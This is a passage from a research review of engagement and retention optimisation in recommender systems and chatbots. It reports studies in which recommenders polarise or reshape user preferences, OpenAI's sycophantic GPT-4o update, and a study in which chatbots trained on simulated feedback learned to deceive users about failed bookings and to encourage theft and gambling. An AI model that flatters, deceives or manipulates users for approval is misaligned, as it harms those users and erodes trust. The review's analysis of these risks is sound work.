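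In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, a basic version that counted only the next gap brought users back after 2.001 days on average. Counting later gaps as well, with a discount factor of 0.9, reduced this to 1.961 days, and the full method reduced it to 1.892. Cai and colleagues then tested the system on real users against a standard method for tuning the weights. After about 100 days, the gains settled at these levels:

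| Measure | Gain over the standard method |
|---|---|
| How often users open the app | 0.450% |
| Daily active users | 0.2% |
| Retention after one day | 0.053% |
| Retention after seven days | 0.063% |

These percentages are small, but 0.2% of 100 million daily users is 200,000 people. Cai and colleagues say that on short-video platforms even a 0.01% gain in retention is statistically significant.

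They also write that retention reflects satisfaction, but every outcome in the live test measures visits. The time until return is also not quite the same as retention. Someone who already uses the app every evening can shorten the time between visits by checking it at lunch too, without changing her next-day retention.

### Coming back to something one would rather use less

Kleinberg and colleagues show how someone can keep returning to a platform that takes more of her time than she would like. In their model of an impulsive and a deliberate decision-maker, the deliberate one also chooses whether to visit at all. Each item is worth v on average while the user still wants to watch, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulses and she moves on to the next one even if she has had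 enough. For a user who visits, the expected results are:

Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she watched afterwards. If v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, making the content more compulsive has these effects:

| p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
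| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

When p is 0.75, she wants to watch two items but watches five. She would get four times as much value from a visit if she could stop after two. Still, a visit is worth slightly more to her than staying away, so she keeps coming back. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p and sets it to maximize session length, each visit will have zero net value to her.

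The same model gives a reason to prefer visits over session length as a measure. Suppose that on a busy day her time is worth 2 instead of 1. Her net value would still be 2 with p at 0, so she would visit, but −4 with p at 0.75, so she would stay away. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the platform should suspect that its content has become more compulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern, which a platform would miss if it measured only session length.

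This advantage depends on users deliberately choosing to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people can also come across a platform's content without deciding to visit, when someone shares it elsewhere. The paper leaves habit formation to future work. A user who opens the app out of habit may visit often even when each visit leaves her worse off.

### What retention fixed and what it left open

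Measuring behavior over longer periods has given platforms reasons to drop some things that annoy people. Google's ads are one example, and YouTube's recommendations are another. Goodrow reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not demoting them. The figure is YouTube's own, but it shows how content that attracts attention today can reduce viewing later.

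YouTube's current help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, lists two goals for the algorithm, helping people find videos they want to watch and maximizing long-term viewer satisfaction. In 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Mozilla has argued that the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement before well-being. A stated goal can't settle this dispute, because what the algorithm recommends depends on which signals YouTube uses as proxies for satisfaction and how it weights them.

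*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways that language models could help recommenders account for long-term outcomes as well as immediate engagement, including estimating proxy rewards and detecting when preferences drift. Detecting drift could help a platform keep up with a user's tastes, but it would not by itself show whether the platform's recommendations had caused the change.

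*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) addresses a technical limit on how far ahead a recommender can optimize. Its system has to learn from records of another policy's choices, so it corrects for the difference between the two policies at each step and multiplies the corrections together. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that sequence gets a weight of about 58. A few unusual sequences can then dominate the results, especially when sequences are long. This helps explain why a platform might optimize for a single session even when it cares about the next three months.

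*DCEO* (2026) aims to estimate causal effects on long-term user value in shopping search. Such estimates would help with credit assignment, because a platform could stop rewarding recommendations for reaching people who would have come back anyway. But even a perfect estimate would credit a recommendation for the habitual visits it caused.

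## Evidence that recommenders shift preferences

Even when a recommender could earn more by changing its users' preferences, researchers can rarely tell from a platform's records whether it has, because people watch different things when their feed changes, even if their tastes stay the same. Some researchers instead simulate users, whose preferences they can read directly because they programmed them. Others run experiments on people and have to infer any change in preferences.

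### A simulated comparison of horizons

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a myopic recommender with one that optimizes over a long horizon. In the paper's simulation, user preferences and items of content are directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between her preference and the item. If her preference is at 130°, her engagement is 1 with an item at 130°, 0.64 with one at 80° and −0.77 with one at 270°. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and she picks one, usually one close to her preference.

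The researchers made users' choices more predictable near 80° and most predictable near 270°, which is far from where users start, around 130°. Predictable users more often pick what suits them, so a recommender can get the most engagement from users who have moved to 270°.

The rule for how preferences change adapts a theory by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to like. At each step, a user tends to adopt preferences that would make her engage more with what she expects to see, though she gives most weight to her current preferences. Carroll and colleagues added the assumption that she expects future feeds to contain mostly what is most common in her current feed. The recommender can therefore influence her preferences by filling her feed with one kind of item, because she then expects more of the same and has a reason to like it.

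The team trained both recommenders by the same method, with a discount factor of 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. A third recommender, which chose at random, served as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. With random recommendations, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender concentrated preferences in the more predictable region around 270°. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but much less strongly.

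To judge these shifts, the researchers scored the items that users picked in three ways and added up the results:

| Preferences used to score the items | Myopic | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those she would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 |

The long-horizon recommender produced 31% more engagement when measured by users' preferences at the time, but the same items were worth almost nothing by users' initial preferences. Its total was 35% lower than the myopic recommender's.

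The 35% depends on giving the three scores equal weight. The last two also penalize changes nobody would regret, so a recommender that helped someone discover opera could lose points. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will flag some harmless shifts. A bigger limitation is that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and they say not all real settings will be like this. The comparison shows what can happen when preferences move easily and some earn the system more reward than others, but not how often real platforms meet those conditions.

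The myopic recommender was not rewarded for later engagement, so making users easier to please in the future did not increase its reward. It still moved their preferences in the same direction, as a side effect of what it showed them.

### Predicting shifts before deployment

A real platform can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to predict preference shifts using only records of what users saw and picked. They used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. A neural network estimated a user's next preferences from their history, and the researchers applied an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices to predict what the user would pick. They trained the network to make the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

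At each step, the network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender being tested offers a mix of items, and the simulation draws a choice and adds it to her history. Repeating this many times forecasts how her preferences would change. The forecasts came close to those of a method given the true rules, and the network could also predict the drift under random recommendations, even though its training data included no such recommendations.

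The network's scores were less exact. It gave the long-horizon recommender a total of 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked that recommender below one trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts. The method also requires knowing how preferences lead to choices. If a platform gets this badly wrong, it may mistake a change in how people choose for a change in what they like.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

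Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a recommender that can earn more clicks by changing users' opinions, which they call user tampering. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make from the same training if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

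The simulated recommender shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999. A "strong left" user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked.

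Suppose the factor is 1.1. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3, but it raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing post from 40% to 44%. The first such right-wing post increases total expected clicks if at least eight left-wing posts follow, but a myopic recommender would never show it because it considers only the immediate loss.

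Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn their preferences. During the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, even though these users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation had no polarization rule for centrists, and the recommender showed them posts that matched their initial preferences. The recommender also used this strategy of first showing opposing posts on new users whose preferences differed from those of the training users.

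The recommender gained surprisingly little reward by polarizing users. A crude baseline earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten posts and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason for concern, because repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though safer ones would have done about as well. But the result also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling out the polarizing strategy.

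The polarization rule has some basis in studies where seeing opposing views made people more polarized, though Kasirzadeh and Evans say their version greatly simplifies the effect. They chose a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, so that it wouldn't settle on a harmless policy when a tampering one produced more reward. The larger systems that platforms use lack this guarantee, so the experiment provides little evidence of how easily they would find the same strategy.

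### Feedback loops, with and without changed tastes

Preferences can also drift without any such strategy. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number. Under its basic rule, a click raises the number a little and an ignored recommendation lowers it by the same amount. A higher number makes the next click more likely. A user whose interest is 0 clicks half the time. If each click adds 0.01, she clicks 73% of the time after 100 more clicks than ignored recommendations, and 95% of the time after 300 more.

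Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. The one that maximized long-term clicks drove the user's interests to extremes fastest, because it chose the items that could change those interests most quickly. The recommender that always showed the items the user currently liked best was second, followed by two that had to learn the user's interests by trial and error. Random recommendations changed the user's interests most slowly, but they also eventually led to extremes.

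This order fits the 2022 comparison, in which the long horizon also produced more change and the short horizon still produced some. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both simulations assume that what a recommender shows can change what people like. Jiang and colleagues also analyze a different rule, under which a user's interest settles at a stable level however often she sees the item. Boredom might work this way. They point out that testing which rule fits a real person requires a good proxy for her interests, which can't be observed directly.

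Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt made the opposite assumption, that users' tastes are fixed. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), they simulated 100 users and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. If two users each watch ten videos and have five in common, their overlap is 5 of the 15 different videos they watched, or one third. The researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

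When a recommender trained only once, similar users temporarily behaved more alike than they did under the ideal recommender. When it kept retraining on choices that its own recommendations had influenced, their behaviour became more and more alike, with no matching gain in how much they valued what they chose. The users who lost the most value also tended to become the most like their nearest neighbour.

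In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users' tastes didn't change, but an analyst looking only at the logs could easily conclude that users who had only seen the same things had come to like them. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found a similar pattern on the film-rating site MovieLens, where the range of films recommended and the range users engaged with both narrowed over time. The simulation shows why this pattern alone can't establish a change in taste.

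### Ratings pulled towards a suggested number

Experiments on people avoid the need to assume how preferences move. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most were told that a recommender system expected them to rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, but the researchers had made these numbers up. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The others gave these ratings:

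| When and how people saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode but before rating it | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The prediction clearly influenced the ratings, but the effect mostly disappeared when people heard that the system was still in development. In a second study, 197 people watched shows that a working recommender had picked for them. The researchers raised its prediction by 1.5 points for some people and lowered it by 1.5 for others. The three-point difference changed the average rating by about half a point, after adjusting for what the system had actually predicted. A third study used ratings of jokes. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the later journal version, reports that the effect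 grows steadily with the size of the distortion.

This is good evidence that recommendations can change what people report, but it is less clear whether they change what people like. The prediction had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, too late to affect their experience of it. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people while they are deciding on their answer. The experiments measured ratings right after viewing, so they can't show whether anyone's taste was different a week later.

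Later research treats the shifted ratings as errors. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes them as a distorted view of users' preferences that makes future recommendations worse. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These errors matter even if people's tastes stay the same, because a system rewarded for high ratings could get more reward by suggesting to people that they will like what it recommends.

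### What field experiments can separate

Field experiments on real feeds can measure behaviour over longer periods, but outside researchers need a platform's help to run them. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on manipulation that companies rarely let researchers study deployed recommenders, since the results could hurt the companies' reputations.

Researchers who get access still have to separate the effect of people's own choices from the effect of the feed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook that measured the two separately and found that users' choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. This is evidence against blaming the algorithm for everything people see, but it doesn't show whether the feed had helped to form the tastes behind those choices.

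*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that stopped matching some users' feeds to their tastes. A recommender typically represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The experiment replaced the embeddings of treated users with ones drawn at random from the range found in the control group. This gives an estimate of what happens when personalization stops. But if treated users then watch or share different posts, the reason may be that they see different posts, not that their tastes have changed. The posts they saw were also less popular than those the control group saw, so the loss of personalization wasn't the only difference between the two feeds.

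Google's ads experiments included a post-period, when both groups saw the same things again. This is harder to arrange on a personalized feed because the recommender also learns from the treatment. Suppose an app promotes cooking videos to some users for two weeks. Afterwards, those users may still watch more cooking videos than other users because they have come to like them, or because the app recorded their clicks and keeps recommending them.

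*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies this problem in a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The intervention works through the recommender, lasts a limited time and targets a narrow range of content. This design lets the researchers distinguish what the recommender learned during the intervention from short-run persuasion and novelty. To detect a lasting change in taste, they would also need a period afterward in which recommendations ignore users' histories.

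The evidence indicates that standard training methods can find policies that shift users' preferences when those preferences are easy to shift and shifting them increases reward. A longer horizon makes this worse. People's stated preferences also respond to what a recommender tells them. However, the evidence doesn't include a measurement, in real users, of how much their tastes shift because a platform optimizes for later behaviour. Few outsiders can look for such an effect, so the lack of a measurement is only weak evidence that the effect is small.

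### What carries over to chatbots

The logic of the tampering simulation also applies to chatbots, and memory may make the strategy easier to carry out. The simulated recommender used about a quarter of its posts to infer a user's politics from her clicks. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may already have a record of a user's politics, her worries about her manager and the kinds of reassurance she responds to, because she has told it.

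A recommender has to learn by trial and error which sequence of existing posts changes people. A chatbot also has less to learn this way. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models seem to learn persuasive and manipulative behaviour from the internet text they are trained on, so training with rewards only has to make that behaviour more frequent. This weakens one reason to doubt that a chatbot would learn to make its users dependent.

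The results of the rating experiments probably apply to chatbots too. A chatbot that tells a user her email is excellent, or that its advice should solve her problem, gives her something like a predicted rating just before she judges the result. The experiments suggest that the effect would depend on how reliable she thinks the chatbot is, but we can't infer the size of the effect in a conversation from a half-point shift in a sitcom rating.

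Jiang and colleagues found that a steadily growing supply of new items, combined with random exploration, could keep interests from running to extremes, but this finding applies poorly to chatbots. A chatbot writes something new every time, yet its replies can repeat the same flattery or the same alarm about the user's manager. New replies would help only if their manner varied too.

The method for predicting shifts would also have to change for chatbots. It assumes that users choose from a known set of items, whereas a chatbot usually gives one reply and the user can answer with anything. It also uses random recommendations to estimate how preferences would develop naturally. People can still watch randomly recommended videos, but random replies would be useless to someone who needs help with an email. It would make more sense to compare chatbot users with people who use no chatbot or a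 plainer one.

Chatbots may be easier to study than feeds in one respect, because a chatbot user usually starts by asking for something, while a feed decides what to offer before the user has said anything. If a user begins asking a chatbot for reassurance before every email, her request is more direct evidence that she has changed than a click on something a feed showed her. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a harder month at work or her discovery that the chatbot is good at reassurance. They would also have to clear the chatbot's memory, or match it across groups, before comparing them, since otherwise the chatbot could keep treating people differently after the experiment had ended.

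## Where return visits and retention enter chatbot development

A chatbot developer can use return visits in three ways. It can include them in the reward used to train the model. It can train several candidate models on other rewards and release the one whose users come back most. Or it can set a target for daily users and let its staff decide how to meet it. In the last two cases, the training algorithm may never receive data on return visits, but the visits can still affect which model people use.

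Public evidence on how return visits and retention enter chatbot development is uneven. Developers have described in some detail how they train on users' quick reactions. OpenAI's choice of a model in April 2025 is unusually well documented because it went wrong. Reporters have uncovered one of OpenAI's targets for daily users, but its effect on the company's models mostly has to be inferred.

### Return visits as a training reward

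Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have all published accounts of how they use people's reactions to train or steer chatbots. The signals they describe, such as Meta's heart reactions, arrive within seconds or minutes. In its postmortem on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that when it chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its guidelines, and whether users like them. It also says it is always experimenting with new signals.

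None of these accounts describes training a chatbot directly on whether users come back weeks later. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, since developers publish just part of what they do. One practical reason to avoid it is that a single response barely changes the chance that someone is still using a chatbot a month later, so retention provides little information about which responses to reinforce.

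Kuaishou's video recommender learned from return times, but it only had to choose eight weights, while a chatbot has to choose every word. A chatbot company could copy Kuaishou more closely by using return times to adjust a few broad settings, such as the chatbot's warmth or the length of its answers. Outsiders would find this hard to detect.

### Chai's thirty-day experiment

Chai runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these bots more engaging. For each message, a language model writes four possible replies. A much smaller reward model scores them, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. This method leaves the language model unchanged and doesn't use reinforcement learning, which the team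 saw as a later step.

The reward models were trained on records of what users did after each reply in earlier chats. One predicted whether the conversation would continue for at least two more user messages. In a chat with ten replies, the first eight would count as good and the last two as bad. This rule scores a reply the same whether the user left because it bored her or because she was content and going to bed. A second model predicted whether the user would accept a reply instead of pressing the button for a new one. A third predicted whether the user would do both.

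These labels are all available within minutes or hours, but the test of the reward models lasted much longer. Chai gave each of them its own group of new users for thirty days, while another group used the chatbot without a reward model. Compared with that last group, the results were:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
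| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the third reward model would have raised that to about 130. The gains in retention grew over the month. The margins of error are about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the third reward model may not really have beaten the second on retention, though both seem to have beaten the first.

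The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that longer sessions don't necessarily mean happier users. Chai's usual testing procedure could therefore have missed a good option. The company normally gave a reward model a month-long test only if it beat the previous best on conversation length in a trial of about twelve hours. The reward model that avoided retries would probably not have reached the month-long test.

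Chai started with the short trial because retention is, according to Irvine and colleagues, challenging and expensive to measure. A month-long test requires the same users to stay with the same chatbot throughout. But things unrelated to what the chatbot writes also affect the results of short trials. When the team added one second of delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

Training on users' ratings worked less well than training on their behaviour. Chai requests a star rating for 5% of replies, and about 84% of the rated replies got the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error. Reward models trained to predict behaviour did better, and each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. An app with more users can collect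 more of this data, so it can steer its chatbot more effectively towards whatever goal it chooses.

The experiment is good evidence that a company can raise month-long retention by rewarding reactions that arrive within minutes, using the longer horizon only for evaluation. It is weaker evidence of why people stayed. A chatbot whose replies people less often want to replace sounds like a better product, and the large gain from the second reward model supports that reading. But the test measured only what people did in the app, so the retention figures could include people who had come to depend on a fictional friend.

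### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an immediate reward signal in training. It then considered a count of return visits when choosing which version to release. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI writes in its postmortem that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

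*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

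The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the release. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. The two accounts differ on how specific the team's warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers noticed that something "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some worried more about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

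OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the objection to releasing HH was based on people's judgement rather than on numbers like those supporting release. The company released HH because users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

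The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, so restoring GG kept its sycophancy along with those improvements.

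Return visits were among the results OpenAI had when it chose HH, but how much they counted is less clear. In the postmortem, OpenAI says that its A/B tests cover thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but it doesn't give the weight of each. We also can't tell whether flattery brought the testers back, because HH differed from earlier versions in its memory and data too, and some testers may have returned because it remembered what they had told it.

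In its first response, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not specify how it would measure that. Return visits would have been an obvious candidate, but HH had already done well on daily returns. This slower signal and the thumbs ratings both supported releasing it. A test lasting months might have given a different result, as it did for Google's ads, if users had grown tired of the flattery, but it might also have given the same one.

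In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. This is a more direct remedy than measuring a candidate's popularity for longer, because it gives staff a way to reject a popular model.

### Return visits as a company target

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used what they had built. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

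In the August 2025 statement that described return visits as a sign of usefulness, OpenAI also argued that its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will keep paying for it. This argument is stronger for users who can easily leave than for someone who can no longer write a difficult email alone, since her dependence will also keep her paying. The statement also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which may shorten a session but don't address how often someone starts one.

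In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff, saying that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, the message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by year's end.

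A company can meet such a target in different ways. Suppose 100 people each open the app three days a week, so about 43 use it on an average day. A 5% increase would bring that to 45. The company could get there by signing up five more people with the same habits, or by turning four of the existing 100 into everyday users. Only the second way requires existing users to open the app more often.

Staff could also reach the goal without changing the model, through advertising, lower prices or new features. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI trained a model to meet it. But Turley's message connected weak usage to the model's manner, so it is reasonable to suspect that the target affected decisions about how the chatbot should behave. OpenAI was already letting users choose among personalities, including "friendly" and "quirky", which also restored some of the older model's warmth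 for people who missed it. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and with a goal like this one, the company has to judge for itself which part of an increase in usage is healthy.

### What companies say the chatbot should pursue

Companion apps are the most open about wanting engagement. Irvine and colleagues write that the critical thing to optimize in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is, and that companies often treat retention as the overall goal. This is partly reasonable, because a novel or a television series also succeeds by making people want more, and someone who opens a chat with a fictional character may only want to be entertained.

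In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI employees argued about whether to let the companion app Replika use the company's technology. Many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Some OpenAI employees thought giving Replika access was risky, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. The companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

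OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids the model to pursue goals beyond those that follow from the Spec and the instructions it receives, including earning revenue for OpenAI or selling upgrades (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan for coding hints and help with emails, and the model should tell her that the free plan may be enough. The section doesn't mention engagement, but its list of forbidden goals is open-ended.

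A few months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) more explicitly described the same section as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" sensibly leaves room for time that does users good, but the company then needs a way to tell the two kinds of time apart. The phrase also covers time spent, while OpenAI says it watches how often people return.

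A developer can also select for something the model itself does not pursue. A model can follow the Spec perfectly, with no goal of bringing users back, and OpenAI can still choose it over other candidates because users came back to it. OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model rather than the whole product and omits much of how the company trains its models. The Spec is not a commitment about which figures managers use to compare candidates.

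The Spec now addresses dependence more directly. OpenAI announced a version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that groups its guidance under five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that followed this value would avoid making a user doubt her own emails, even if her doubts would bring her back every day. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

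The new Model Spec also addresses the problem of judging a response too soon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because it fails people in situations they did not foresee. The passage also criticizes a model that privately decides what someone really wants. OpenAI says the model should instead point out what a user may have overlooked, such as the chance that she will regret an angry email, and then let her decide. Here the model considers a later outcome without being rewarded for what the user does later. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

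Anthropic takes a comparable position in its constitution for Claude. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend who cares about them, because they get real value and not because they feel compelled. This distinction is right, but a count of return visits includes people who return for either reason.

To tell them apart, a developer needs a second measurement to compare with the count. In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for launching models. By October, it had published new benchmarks that covered emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If a candidate model brings people back more often but scores badly on such a benchmark, staff who object to its release can cite that score, which the Model Behavior team could not do when it objected to HH.

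## What chatbots learn to do when user reactions are the reward

Chai's experiment showed that a company can keep more people on its app by using their reactions as the reward, but it measured what users did, not how the chatbot's replies changed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the reactions of simulated users and read the replies to see what the models had learned to write. They simulated the users because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's feedback would have been costly and, in the situations they chose, ethically doubtful.

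### Training on simulated ratings

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. A second copy of the model rated its replies from the user's point of view. In one setting these ratings were too unrealistic, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Each round of training had four steps:

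1. The chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. The rating model scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the program averages the scores over the conversation.
3. The program treats the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. It ignores the rest.
4. Training makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.

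The updated chatbot then talks to new users, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising. The team tried this in four settings:

| Setting | Rated replies | What the simulated users reward | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for something harmful they want to do, such as drinking or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking help | 2 | Not hearing that the booking tool has failed, which it always does | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
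| Advice on actions | 2 | Later replies, if they took a risky step and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge them into it |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one case, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asks whether she can take medication from work and sell it for gambling money. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Harmful behaviour increased in the same way in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

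The chatbot found these replies by chance variation alone. A slightly more encouraging reply earns a slightly higher rating at once, so training can move towards the harmful reply in small steps. Hooking a user, as argued earlier, is hard to learn by trial and error because it took three bad weeks before the reward increased.

### When the reward depends on what the user does next

In the advice setting, the reward depends partly on how the chatbot's reply affects the user. Suppose a simulated user asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini estimates the probability that the user will play, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who play have a good time and tend to rate the next reply higher. The program averages the ratings of both replies, so the first reply's reward depends partly on whether the user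 played.

This is the same chain as in the theory, but the episode lasts only two replies and the user's state is just whether she took one action, so there is no development of tastes or skills over months. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead to better ratings, as they do here, but argue that some real users do enjoy such actions at first and that a chatbot could learn to identify those users.

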